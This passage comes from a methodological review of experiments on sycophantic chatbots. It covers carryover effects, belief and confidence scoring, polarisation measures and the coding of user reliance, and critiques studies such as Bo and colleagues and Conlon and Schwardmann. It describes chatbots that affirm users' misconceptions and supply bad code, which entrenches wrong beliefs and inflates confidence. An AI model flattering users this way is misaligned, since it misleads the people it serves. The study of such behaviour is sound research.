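Many papers report one coefficient for order, which is easy to misread. An order main effect is a difference in overall scores between people who started with different chatbots. An order-by-chatbot interaction means that the difference in scores between the chatbots depends on which came first.

In the worked example, people who started with the low-sycophancy chatbot score 4 points higher on average over their two rounds. Practice doesn't contribute to this difference, because both groups had a second round. The difference equals (*c*ₗ − *c*ₕ)/2, which is the error in the estimated effect of sycophancy. But it also includes any chance difference between the two groups, so it is an imprecise estimate of that error.

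The interaction is the difference between −2 and −30, or 28 points. It equals 2*g* + *c*ₕ + *c*ₗ, so 20 of the 28 points come from practice. In an experiment with two chatbots and two rounds, a significant interaction therefore does not show that carryover occurred. Carryover can also be present without a significant interaction, since practice and carryover can offset each other.

Bo and colleagues included a main effect of order in their analysis but no order-by-chatbot interaction. People who started with the low-sycophancy chatbot had final belief scores 2.88 points lower (standard error 4.06, *p* = .53), with a 95% confidence interval from about −11 to +5. By the algebra above, carryover could have made the harm from sycophancy look up to 11 points larger or up to 5 points smaller than it was. This uncertainty is large relative to the estimated effect of −21.58, which comes from a model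 where the effect can vary with how often people use chatbots.

The interval is only a rough guide because the analysis also adjusts for beliefs at the start of each round. If the first chatbot had already changed what people believed about the second program, this adjustment would remove part of the carryover. For the number of correct beliefs, the order coefficient was −0.10 (*p* = .88). The standard error was 0.61 on a logarithmic scale, so the odds of a correct belief could have been three times higher or lower in one order than in the other.

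Researchers can learn more from an interaction when an experiment has more rounds and a control, because decisions made without a chatbot show the effect of practice separately. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the baseline chatbot drew people with opposite leanings together by 0.179 standard deviations in the first five tasks and 0.236 in the last five. The difference was not significant (*p* = .36), nor was the variation across the ten task positions (*p* = .91).

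They argue that this rules out contrast as the explanation for their main result. If the baseline chatbot brought people together only because it seemed critical after the more sycophantic one, its effect should have been larger in later tasks, when more people had used both. The clear effect in the first five tasks makes it unlikely that contrast explains most of the result, but it could still explain a smaller part. The *p*-value implies a standard error of about 0.06 for the difference between the halves, so the later effect could be up to 0.18 standard deviations stronger. Contrast is also possible within the first half, since many participants had already used the more sycophantic chatbot by then.

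A sharper test would use only the baseline conversations that participants had before their first conversation with the more sycophantic chatbot. The design should have produced about 1,200 of these, nearly a quarter of the total. The researcher could compare them with decisions people made without a chatbot at the same stage.

In Study 5, where the three chatbots came in random order, Ibrahim and colleagues did not find that people favoured the first one they tried (*p* = .81). With 500 participants, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points around the one-third expected by chance, so a large advantage for the first chatbot is unlikely. But the test combines the second and third chatbots, so it could not detect a preference for the last one at the expense of the middle one. It also does not show whether the sycophantic chatbot was more popular straight after the challenging one, as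 a contrast effect would predict.

Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference between the first, second and third games, but they warn that particular sequences could still cause carryover. Someone who first watches the AI trade boldly on their behalf may copy its strategy in later games, while someone who starts with the AI as a coach may trust it differently. They consider 81 groups too few to test for such effects. Ryu and colleagues, who studied 31 people, do not report a test of order or carryover in the main text.

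### Why a null result says little

These tests have little power in a small experiment. In the worked example, with 24 people and the same assumptions as before, the order main effect of 4 points has a standard error of nearly 9. A test at the 5% level would detect it only about 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false-positive rate expected without carryover. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 900 people. With 24 people, a result of *p* = .5 therefore provides almost no evidence about whether carryover of this size exists.

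Medical statisticians once had a standard procedure for this problem, which Grizzle (1965) proposed in *The Two-Period Change-Over Design and Its Use in Clinical Trials*. The researcher first tested for differential carryover, at a lenient threshold such as 10%, then analysed only the first round if the test was significant and both rounds if it was not. Freeman (1989) showed in *The Performance of the Two-Stage Analysis of Two-Treatment, Two-Period Crossover Trials* that this procedure gives misleading results.

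The carryover test and the first-round comparison use some of the same data. Suppose that neither sycophancy nor carryover has any effect, but the people who happen to start with the high-sycophancy chatbot are weaker students. They will score lower in both rounds, so the carryover test may come out significant. If it does, the researcher discards the second round and compares the two groups on the first, where the lower scores look like harm from sycophancy. A nominal 5% test then has a false-positive rate of about 7% to 9.5%, depending on how strongly people's two scores correlate. When carryover is real, the carryover test usually fails to detect it, so the researcher uses the biased average.

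Before collecting data, researchers should therefore decide whether to analyze one round or both. If a pilot or the nature of the task suggests that carryover will be small compared with the effect of interest, they can commit to using both. If not, the main analysis should use only the first round, with enough participants to support it, or each person should use only one chatbot. In either case, the paper should report the average for each chatbot in each round, separately for each order, so that readers can calculate the first-round difference and compare it with the overall result.

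## Measuring changes in belief and confidence

The worked examples so far have treated a participant's beliefs as a single score. How researchers compute that score can determine whether sycophancy appears to have any effect. For example, a chatbot that agrees with everything may make people more confident in their answers without changing any of them, and a score based only on the answers would miss this effect.

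### Scoring beliefs against a right answer

In the belief quiz by Bo and colleagues, participants give each statement a slider rating *r* from −100 to 100, where 0 means unsure. The score *c* is *r* for a true statement and −*r* for a false one, so a positive score indicates a correct belief.

Bo and colleagues summarised the scores of *P* participants on *N* statements in two ways:

confidence-weighted accuracy = (1/*P*) Σₚ (1/*N*) Σₙ *c*ₚₙ

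count-based accuracy = (1/*P*) Σₚ (1/*N*) Σₙ **1**(*c*ₚₙ > 0)

The symbol **1**(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first measure is the average score, and the second is the share of beliefs on the correct side of zero.

Suppose that Omar, an invented participant, rates four statements about the income program before and after using a chatbot:

| Statement | Truth | Slider before → after | Score before → after |
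|---|---|---|---|
| The main goal is to improve the test *F*₁ score | True | 20 → 90 | 20 → 90 |
| The training dataset has outliers | False | −10 → −60 | 10 → 60 |
| The random seed does not significantly affect performance | True | 30 → 80 | 30 → 80 |
| A primary problem is that the features are not scaled | False | 70 → 30 | −70 → −30 |

His confidence-weighted accuracy rises from (20 + 10 + 30 − 70)/4 = −2.5 to (90 + 60 + 80 − 30)/4 = 50. His count-based accuracy is 75% both times because he gets only the last statement wrong. By contrast, someone who moves two of four scores from −5 to 5 gains 50 percentage points in count-based accuracy but only 5 points in confidence-weighted accuracy.

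The count doesn't reflect Omar's progress on feature scaling, and it scores an unsure answer of 0 the same as a confident mistake. The weighted measure can rise merely because people become more confident. A participant with eight scores of 20 and four of −20 averages 6.7. If a chatbot doubles their confidence in every answer, including the wrong ones, the average doubles to 13.3.

Bo and colleagues describe a rise in confidence-weighted accuracy as better calibration, but calibration means that confidence matches the chance of being right. Someone who thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true should report mild confidence, yet they would get the highest expected score on this measure by moving the slider to 100. A researcher interested in calibration could convert the ratings to probabilities and compute a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the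 truth, which penalises unjustified certainty. Bo and colleagues used a version of this score for their screening quiz but not for the belief quiz.

### Results of the belief quiz

Confidence-weighted accuracy rose significantly with the low-sycophancy chatbot (*p* = .001) but not with the high-sycophancy one (*p* = .51), after correction for ten tests. Bo and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks people's changes by size, then compares the sum of the ranks for increases with the sum for decreases. With 24 people, the ranks add up to at most 300. The smaller sum was 11 for the low version and 106 for the high one, so nearly all the sizeable changes with the low version were improvements, while changes with the high version were more mixed. The paper reports an effect size of 0.63 for the high version, on a scale from −1 to 1, but a sum of 106 implies no more than about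 0.3.

The number of correct beliefs after the conversation did not differ significantly between the chatbots (*p* = .62). Bo and colleagues suggest that both chatbots moved people towards more accurate beliefs, but only the low-sycophancy one convinced them. That would fit the difference between the two measures, as it does in Omar's case.

However, the test was too imprecise to show that the counts were the same. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about a tenfold reduction in the odds of a correct belief to a fourfold increase. The 24 participants gave 576 final ratings, which should have produced a much narrower interval. The published standard errors are about the size expected from 48 yes-or-no answers, which suggests that the statistical model treated each twelve-statement quiz as a single answer. If so, a reanalysis might find an effect on the counts.

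The low version seems to have helped more with some statements than others. Bo and colleagues point to larger gains on statements about the task's goal, the random seed and feature scaling. All three topics also appear in the guide listing misconceptions for the inference model to look for, so the quiz partly tested whether the chatbot had passed on the contents of its guide. That is a reasonable test of whether corrections reached participants, but it does not show that they got better at diagnosing problems the guide left out.

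### Beliefs that started out wrong

Bo and colleagues also divided the answers by whether the first rating was correct, neutral or wrong, since sycophancy should matter most for wrong beliefs. Initially wrong beliefs improved significantly with the low-sycophancy chatbot (*p* = .028) but not with the high-sycophancy one (*p* = .77). Neither chatbot significantly changed beliefs that were already correct. Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions. The results are consistent with misconceptions persisting, but they do not show that people came to hold them more strongly.

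Selecting wrong beliefs leads to regression to the mean. A slider rating depends partly on chance, such as how someone happened to read the statement at that moment, so ratings that are unusually low the first time tend to be higher the second time, even if nobody has learned anything.

Suppose that scores average 10 both times and that the correlation between a person's first and second ratings of a statement is 0.7. If the initially wrong scores average −40, their expected average on the second quiz is

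10 + 0.7 × (−40 − 10) = −25.

That is a 15-point improvement without any learning. The initially correct scores would similarly fall, for example from 45 to about 34, so the average over all statements would not change.

Some of the improvement with the low version may therefore be an artefact. But regression to the mean cannot easily explain a difference between the chatbots, because it should raise initially wrong scores by a similar amount with both if people start from similar beliefs. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking each question twice before the conversation, using the first answer to decide which beliefs are wrong and the second as the starting point for measuring change. People might remember their first answers, so it would help to reword the questions or put another activity in between.

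The two *p*-values also do not show that the chatbots had different effects. For example, wrong beliefs might improve by 20 points with one chatbot and 8 with the other, each with a standard error of 7. With 24 people, the first change is significant (*p* = .009) and the second is not (*p* = .26). But the 12-point difference between them has a standard error of √(7² + 7²) = 9.9 if a person's two changes are unrelated. The difference is therefore not significant (*p* = .24), and the data are compatible with the chatbots having the same effect.

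The right test compares the changes directly. For each participant, the researcher averages the change in initially wrong beliefs with each chatbot, subtracts one average from the other, and tests whether the differences are centred on zero. Bo and colleagues did use a regression to compare the chatbots directly on confidence-weighted accuracy over all twelve statements, and they found a significant difference, so that part of their conclusion doesn't depend on the two separate tests.

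For wrong beliefs, the closest thing to a direct comparison between the chatbots is a table of how many beliefs moved between wrong, neutral and correct. The pattern differed between the chatbots (*p* = .005), mainly because the low-sycophancy version turned more wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones. But the test treats the 576 pairs of ratings as independent, although each person contributed 24. Someone who wrongly thinks the wine model is overfit may get several statements wrong for that one reason. The low-sycophancy version probably corrected more mistakes, but the evidence is weaker than the *p*-value suggests.

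### Changing sides and changing strength

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures that separate changes in what users believe from changes in how confident they are, even when a question has no right answer. The paper's within-subjects experiment varied how detailed and confident the AI's answers were, not how sycophantic, but the measures also suit studies of sycophancy.

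The 304 participants judged factual claims and opinions on a slider, read an AI response and then judged them again. The slider had no midpoint, so everyone had to take a side. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the ratings before and after, rescaled to run from −50 to 50, and let *a* be 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. Then

belief switch = 1 if *x*₁ × *x*₂ < 0, and 0 otherwise,

belief shift = *a* × (*x*₂ − *x*₁).

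A switch means the person changed sides. A positive shift means they moved towards the AI's position, whether or not they crossed the middle. If someone at 20 reads an opposing response and ends at 5, the switch is 0 and the shift is −1 × (5 − 20) = 15. If they end at −10, the switch is 1 and the shift is 30.

Wu and colleagues found that people changed sides to agree with the AI in 21.0% of judgements. In another 37.7%, they moved towards it without changing sides, becoming either surer of a view it shared (28.7%) or less sure of one it opposed (9.0%). Measuring only changes of side would have missed these shifts. Highly confident responses also tended to shift beliefs but reversed them less often.

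A sycophantic chatbot takes the user's side, so *a* has the same sign as *x*₁. Users who move towards the chatbot become more convinced of their original view, and they can move all the way to its position without switching sides. A chatbot that argues back can make users switch, so researchers who record only whether people changed their minds will tend to detect its effect and miss that of the sycophantic chatbot. Researchers also need to leave room on the scale for users to become more convinced, since someone who starts at 48 out of 50 can rise only two points.

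Wu and colleagues found that people moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of judgements, partly because some had misread it. The figure fell to 12.2% when they used the position that participants thought the AI had taken. Participants are also likely to misread a passive chatbot that avoids taking sides, so it is worth asking them what they thought the chatbot favoured. This question should come after the last round because it draws attention to the chatbot's behaviour.

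### Confidence and open-mindedness in moral dilemmas

Ryu and colleagues measured both choice and conviction. Before and after each conversation, participants chose between two options and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They changed their choice in only 3.2% of conversations, but their confidence rose with every chatbot:

| Chatbot | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| Active sycophancy | 9.0 points |
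| Passive sycophancy | 8.4 points |
| Neutral | 4.7 points |

About half of the rise with the sycophantic chatbots also occurred with the neutral one. Some of this shared rise may come from thinking about the dilemma for longer, or from having committed to an answer. The experiment had no control without a chatbot, so it can't show how much. Sycophancy accounts for the remaining difference of roughly four points. Ryu and colleagues call this difference significant, but they report no test statistic or *p*-value for it in the text.

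When there is no right answer, a rise in confidence is not necessarily harmful, and the same rise on the slider could reflect different experiences. One participant said that responding to the neutral chatbot's challenges had made their thoughts more concrete and given them more confidence. Another said that the actively sycophantic chatbot had made them focus only on the option they had already chosen.

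When a task has a right answer, researchers can analyze confidence separately for people who get it wrong. Batista and Griffiths planned such a comparison for participants who never discovered the hidden number rule, since any increase in their confidence was unjustified. If a task has no right answer, researchers need other evidence of how well people reasoned.

Ryu and colleagues used ten statements adapted from a scale of actively open-minded thinking, which is the willingness to consider evidence against one's own view. The statements form three groups: dogmatism, fact resistance and liberalism. Higher scores mean greater openness on all three, despite the names of the first two. The average dogmatism score was 5.18 out of 7 for the neutral chatbot, 4.09 for the active one and 4.29 for the passive one (*p* = .002 overall). The neutral chatbot also scored highest on fact resistance (*p*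 = .003) and liberalism (*p* < .001).

These differences are much clearer than the differences in confidence, but many of the statements describe the conversation as much as the participant's thinking. For example, a participant can hardly agree with "In this conversation, I was able to learn from challenging questions" if the chatbot asked none. Another statement is about whether new information or evidence led them to revise their thoughts. The sycophantic chatbots were supposed to leave out challenges and opposing considerations, so low scores partly confirm that the chatbots followed their prompts. The scores do not show that participants became less open-minded in general, or that they would be less open in their next conversation.

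A more direct measure would be to ask participants, before and after each conversation, for the best reasons to choose the option they rejected. Raters who did not know which chatbot each person had used could then count and grade the reasons. If sycophancy narrows people's thinking, participants should gain fewer good reasons from a conversation with the sycophantic chatbot.

The results for responsibility were inconclusive. Participants rated three statements, including "The final responsibility for this decision lies with me", before and after each conversation. The differences between chatbots narrowly missed significance (*p* = .051). Ryu and colleagues interpret this as a consistent sense of responsibility, but acknowledge that the test was underpowered. A result so close to the threshold is poor evidence that the chatbots had the same effect. Also, one of the three statements is about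 intending to rely on external advice, and a person can plan to take advice while still feeling fully responsible for the decision.

### Polarisation of choices

Conlon and Schwardmann studied economic decisions ranging from problems with a right answer to matters of taste. To compare these decisions, the researchers measured whether a chatbot moved people further in the direction they already favoured. Before the conversation, participants stated only a leaning, such as sending a stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount", so they had no earlier figure to stick to.

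Polarisation is the average choice of people who leaned up minus the average choice of people who leaned down. Here is an invented example in which people can send up to $3:

| | Leaning up | Leaning down | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | $1.80 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| Chatbot | $1.70 | $0.70 | $1.00 |

The chatbot reduces polarisation by $0.20. If choices made without a chatbot have a standard deviation of $1, the change is −0.20 standard deviations. Dividing by the standard deviation lets the researcher average results across tasks measured in dollars, hours or percentages.

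In a regression, the effect is *β*₁ − *β*₂, where *β*₁ is the chatbot's effect on the choices of people leaning up and *β*₂ is its effect on the choices of those leaning down. In the example, *β*₁ is −0.10 and *β*₂ is 0.10, so the difference is −0.20. A positive difference would mean the chatbot moved the two groups' choices further apart. The measure requires a control condition without a chatbot, but it doesn't require questions that have a right answer.

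The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people leaning down by 0.103. Polarisation therefore fell by 0.216 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.28), about a fifth of the gap between the two groups without a chatbot. With the more sycophantic chatbot, polarisation fell by only 0.033, which was not statistically significant (interval from a fall of 0.10 to a rise of 0.04). However, of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot similar to ChatGPT would increase polarisation.

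When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced participants' choices in the three two-option tasks with their certainty about those choices, the reduction in polarisation with the ordinary chatbot shrank from 0.216 to 0.141 but remained clearly significant. The more sycophantic chatbot had an average effect near zero, but the effect differed between models. With GPT-4o it reduced polarisation by 0.118, while with GPT-5.2 it had an estimated increase of 0.054, which was not significant.

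Polarisation between two groups can fall because each has learned something, or because a confusing conversation has made everyone answer more randomly, so a fall doesn't always mean better decisions. In the seven tasks with a right answer, Conlon and Schwardmann could measure people's errors to check whether decisions had improved. They also asked certain participants how certain they were that their choice was the best one, and how confident they were that the right answer lay on one side of a threshold. They could use the second question to calculate polarisation in confidence as well as in choices.

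| Outcome (in standard deviations, compared with no chatbot) | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation of choices | −0.216 | −0.033 (not significant) |
| Polarisation of confidence | −0.072 | +0.120 |
| Size of errors, where there is a right answer | −0.122 | −0.097 |
| Certainty, where there is a right answer | +0.155 | +0.170 |
| Certainty, other tasks | +0.127 | +0.196 |

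The ordinary chatbot made people more accurate, so it did not simply add noise. The more sycophantic one may also have made them more accurate, but its effect on errors fell to 0.043 and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks. In tasks without a right answer, the more sycophantic chatbot made people significantly more certain than the ordinary one did. It also pushed the confidence of people with opposite leanings further apart, although their choices stayed about as far apart as without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann emphasise the result for choices, but the result for confidence is closer to what critics of sycophancy fear.

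### Reconciling these results with evidence of harm

It may seem contradictory that a sycophantic chatbot brought people's decisions closer together while other experiments found that sycophancy entrenches them. Much of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what each experiment compared:

| Experiment | Sycophantic chatbot compared with | Task | Result for the sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
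| Bo and colleagues | A chatbot that corrects mistakes | Debugging | Less accurate beliefs, weighted by confidence |
| Ryu and colleagues | A chatbot that argues both sides | Moral dilemmas | Larger rise in confidence, less reported open-mindedness |
| Cheng and colleagues | A chatbot that condemns the user's conduct | Real personal conflicts | People felt more in the right and less willing to make amends |
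| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot | Economic decisions | Choices 0.183 standard deviations further apart |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot | Economic decisions | No significant change in polarisation of choices |

In the first four rows, people ended up more attached to their starting position, or further from the truth, with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the less sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann found this too. Their surprising result comes from comparing chatbots with no chatbot, which the other three experiments in the table did not do. An ordinary chatbot can be sycophantic and still mention something the user overlooked. Making it more sycophantic removes much of that benefit, but doesn't necessarily leave people worse off than deciding alone.

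The choice of comparison can also make an ordinary chatbot look harmful. Batista and Griffiths found that far fewer people discovered the hidden rule with ordinary GPT-5.1 than with randomly chosen examples. But random examples are unusually good evidence for that puzzle, and the experiment had no group that received no further examples. Ordinary chatbots may therefore still be better than no further evidence, even if they are worse than a good source of it.

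The task probably matters too. Someone deciding how to divide $3 has held their view for about a minute and has little reason to defend it, whereas someone describing a quarrel with a friend is judging their own behaviour and may want to hear that they were right. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is at stake.

Their own data give only a weak hint of this. The more sycophantic chatbot's estimated effect on polarisation was +0.077 standard deviations in tasks with a moral element and −0.031 in the other tasks. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero or from the other. The moral tasks were also mostly about small sums of money or hypothetical policies, so they do not test what would happen in a real quarrel.

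The outcomes also differed. In the moral dilemmas, people kept their choices but became more confident. In the economic decisions, the more sycophantic chatbot polarised confidence but not choices. The political experiments by Rathje and colleagues fit the same pattern, since the sycophantic chatbot affected attitudes and certainty, not choices.

Added confidence could still affect behaviour later, for example by making someone less likely to seek a second opinion or reconsider when circumstances change. None of these experiments followed participants long enough to test this. A researcher could test it in the same session by presenting new evidence against the participant's choice after the last conversation about it. The researcher would then record whether people who had used the sycophantic chatbot were slower to change their minds.

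## Measuring reliance on the chatbot's advice

A belief quiz does not measure reliance, because someone can hold the right belief about a program and still paste in the chatbot's bad code. Counting how often people take the chatbot's advice doesn't measure it well either. Suppose two participants each follow eight of ten suggestions. If the first participant's eight were all good, but six of the second participant's eight were bad, only the second over-relied.

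A low reliance rate can also be a bad sign. In the debugging experiment, participant P23 told the low-sycophancy chatbot that the income model couldn't be overfit because it had only six features. The chatbot corrected this and suggested fixes, which P23 ignored. P23 later gave the chatbot a low reliability rating because it had insisted that overfitting was a problem.

Researchers have to judge reliance against the quality of the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice that did this by measuring over-reliance (following wrong advice), under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) or related outcomes. Many also reported the agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions that match the advice, or the switch fraction, which is the share that people change after seeing it. Neither depends on whether the advice was right.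 Trust ratings don't show whether reliance was appropriate either, because people may trust a system just because it agrees with them.

### Coding a debugging session

Bo and colleagues coded reliance from a record of each session, in four steps:

1. List every query, chatbot reply and code change in order.
2. Label each of these events. Every event gets a label for the type of action, and replies and code changes also get one for the outcome, such as whether a reply was helpful or led the participant astray.
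3. Group the events into chunks, each with a single goal, such as getting one new feature to work.
4. Assign each chunk to one of five categories.

| Category | What the participant did |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Made a conceptually wrong change because the chatbot recommended it |
| Under-reliance | Did not make a correct and helpful change that the chatbot suggested |
| Appropriate reliance on the chatbot | Made a correct change because the chatbot recommended it |
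| Appropriate self-reliance | Did not make a wrong or irrelevant change that the chatbot suggested |
| Conceptual discussion | Asked about a concept or definition and left the code alone |

The coders judged whether a change was right in principle, regardless of how it affected the score. This suits the wine program because some correct repairs to it have no immediate effect.

Take an invented participant, Tomas, who has the income program and the high-sycophancy chatbot. He wrongly suspects that the features need rescaling.

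| Event | Action label | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas asks whether he should rescale the features | Misconception lead | (queries have none) |
| The chatbot endorses the idea and supplies code | Confirmatory | Leads astray |
| Tomas adds the code, and the score stays the same | Major change | Worsen |
| Tomas adjusts the rescaling and runs the program again | Minor change | Same/error |

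These events share one goal, so they form one chunk, which counts as over-reliance. The third event gets the label "worsen" because the change is conceptually wrong, even though the score did not fall.

Tomas then asks what a tree's maximum depth controls. He reads the answer and changes nothing, so this chunk counts as a conceptual discussion. Finally, he asks whether the model might be overfit. The chatbot agrees, correctly this time, and supplies code that limits the depth. He adds the code, so this chunk counts as appropriate reliance.

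If the three chunks took six, two and four minutes, Tomas spent 50% of his time in over-reliance, 17% in conceptual discussion and 33% in appropriate reliance. Bo and colleagues scaled every session to the same length before combining these shares, so that slower participants did not count more.

Shares of time reflect how long people spent on each mistake as well as how many mistakes they made. Participant P5 asked the high-sycophancy chatbot one misconceived question about the wine program and received irrelevant code. P5 then spent several exchanges trying to get the code to run, and later said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Counting chunks instead of minutes would give such an episode much less weight.

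### Similar reliance on worse advice

Participants brought misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often. They also relied on the two chatbots, whether appropriately or too much, in a similar share of chunks (*p* = .83). But they spent significantly more time over-relying on the high-sycophancy chatbot (*p* < .0004) and significantly more time relying appropriately on the low-sycophancy one (*p* < .004).

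Bo and colleagues report that over-reliance made up 47.4% of interactions with the high-sycophancy chatbot and 3% with the other. These figures are almost certainly average shares of session time, although "interactions" suggests a count of messages. The analysis they describe used shares of time. The published *p*-value also supports this reading, since a standard test of 47.4% against 3%, with 24 sessions per chatbot, gives *z* = 3.54 and a *p*-value just under .0004.

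The gap does not show that sycophancy made people more willing to follow bad advice. Ignoring the difference between time and number of chunks, one can write

over-reliance = *P*(bad advice) × *P*(following it | bad advice).

The high-sycophancy chatbot's agreement may have increased over-reliance by making more of its advice bad, without making participants more likely to follow it. For example, if participants followed 79% of bad advice from either chatbot, and 60% of the high-sycophancy chatbot's advice was bad compared with 4% of the other's, over-reliance would be about 47% and 3%, as in the experiment. The similar rates of overall reliance fit this explanation, although a *p*-value of .83 does not prove that the rates were equal.

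The paper defines over-reliance in two ways. The codebook counts any wrong change that follows from the chatbot's recommendation, but the description of the method says that over-reliance is indicated by a misconceived query, a confirming reply and an inappropriate action. A chatbot that corrects misconceptions seldom gives a confirming reply, so its users can rarely be counted as over-relying under the second definition.

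To measure willingness to follow bad advice, a researcher would have to divide the number of bad suggestions each person followed by the number they received. Many participants would have received none from the low-sycophancy chatbot, so the rate would be undefined for them. The researcher could solve this by having both chatbots give the same wrong suggestion near the end of the session. The last conversation in the experiment by Jones and colleagues worked similarly.

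### Scores of the repaired programs

Bo and colleagues also scored the repaired programs on held-out data. Participants achieved 49.29% of the possible improvement with the low-sycophancy chatbot (standard deviation 41.24) and 4.78% with the high-sycophancy one (standard deviation 62.98). The difference is significant (*t*(23) = −3.38, *p* = .003), with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 72 percentage points.

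This is useful supporting evidence because a computer calculated the scores, so no coder's judgement could affect them. It also shows that the difference in reliance probably mattered for the work.

With the high-sycophancy chatbot, people improved their programs by an average of 4.78%, which did not differ significantly from zero (*p* = .72). The confidence interval runs from about −22% to 31%, so a moderate improvement remains possible, and Bo and colleagues' conclusion that people did not improve their programs at all is too strong. The large standard deviation means that results varied widely, with some people making their programs worse.

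The score cannot replace the coding because it does not show how a participant arrived at it. A participant may ignore good advice and find the solution alone, or follow good advice and not score higher right away.

### How far to trust the coding

Bo and colleagues argue that the lead coder needed the experience of building the chatbots and running the sessions to interpret long sequences of actions that an outsider might misread. To limit bias, a second researcher, who had observed only two sessions, shared the coding. But both coders knew the hypothesis, and the published procedure includes no step to hide from them which chatbot a participant had used.

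The two coders measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. The average was 0.71, above the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set. For the five reliance categories it was 0.67. If chance agreement were 25%, coders who agreed on 75% of chunks would get this value, so they may have disagreed on as many as a quarter. The lowest value, 0.58, was for whether a code change was an improvement, which is the judgement that separates over-reliance from appropriate reliance.

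These agreement values are imprecise because they come from only six of the 48 sessions with a chatbot. Most participants exchanged just two to ten rounds of messages with each chatbot, so six sessions contain few chunks. Even high agreement would not rule out a shared bias. If both coders expected the high-sycophancy chatbot to mislead people, they could make the same mistakes. If this led them to overstate the share of time spent over-relying by 25 percentage points, the true share would be about 22%, which is still far above 3% but less than half the published figure.

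Hiding the chatbot's name from coders would not be enough, because the high-sycophancy version began every reply by affirming the user. A better method is to split the work so that nobody sees the whole conversation:

- One coder sees only the program before and after each change, and judges whether the change is conceptually correct.
- Another sees only the technical suggestions, without the chatbot's praise or the participant's question, and judges whether they are correct.
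- A computer compares the suggested code with the participant's change to establish whether the participant adopted it.

A fixed rule can then combine the three results into a reliance category. The rule would miss advice that participants took without copying any code, so someone would still need to check those cases. The coder who judges suggestions might guess which chatbot made them from how bad they are, but the coder who judges code changes would have much less evidence to guess from.

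The statistical test has a different problem. It treats each session as a single yes-or-no result and the two sets of sessions as coming from different people. Even so, the main result survives a paired analysis. For each participant, let *D* be the share of time in over-reliance with the high-sycophancy chatbot minus the share with the other. Because shares lie between 0 and 1, the average of *D*² cannot exceed the sum of the two average shares, and so

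variance of *D* ≤ (0.474 + 0.03) − 0.444² = 0.307.

A paired *t*-test on the 24 differences would therefore give a *t* of at least 0.444/√(0.307/23) = 3.8, with *p* below .001. The doubt about the main result concerns how the coders classified the time, so a better test would not remove it.

This reassurance does not apply to the comparisons of queries and chunks, which pool events from all participants, so someone who sends ten messages counts five times as much as someone who sends two. Calculating a rate for each person with each chatbot would give everyone equal weight and allow each person's rates to be compared between chatbots. It would also show whether most people over-relied more with the high-sycophancy chatbot or a few over-relied on it for nearly the whole session.

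### Comparing initial and final decisions

Hand coding is slow, and most experiments on AI advice avoid it. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice and then decided again. If the question has a right answer, a computer can classify the result. The table shows six of the eight possible combinations under two common schemes:

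| Initial decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional scheme | Appropriateness scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct reliance on AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect reliance on AI |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
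| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |

The appropriateness scheme counts only cases in which the initial decision and the advice differ, since someone who already agreed with the advice has not clearly relied on it (*Knowing About Knowing*, 2023). The scheme produces two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong initial decisions that people correct after receiving right advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) defines relative self-reliance as the share of right initial decisions that people keep after receiving wrong advice.

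Neither scheme handles sycophancy well. A sycophantic chatbot mostly agrees with people, so its typical harm falls in the top row, where someone starts out wrong, hears that they are right and stays wrong. The appropriateness scheme leaves these cases out, while the traditional scheme counts them all as over-reliance, even when the person would have stuck to the mistake without advice.

Measures on a continuous scale have the same weakness. Weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

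weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate)/(advice − initial estimate).

A user who first estimates 40, is advised 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of advice of (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. If the chatbot endorses the initial estimate of 40, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined.

Hand coding does not fully solve this problem. Tomas might have rescaled the features even without the chatbot's encouragement, but the coders would still attribute the change to its advice. Only a control condition without a chatbot would show how often people persist with such mistakes without encouragement.

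Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that measures based on initial and final decisions assume a single piece of advice, while a chatbot's influence can build up over many replies, some of them only partly right. They suggest tracking what people adopt from turn to turn, measuring how much they edit the chatbot's text, and recording whether they check its claims. In a debugging session, a computer could log most of this.

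They also suggest judging reliance by its outcome, so that a user who relies on a chatbot and fails to reach their goal would count as over-reliant. In debugging, this would penalise bad luck, because a participant who took correct advice about the wine program but ran out of time before rescaling the features would count as over-reliant.

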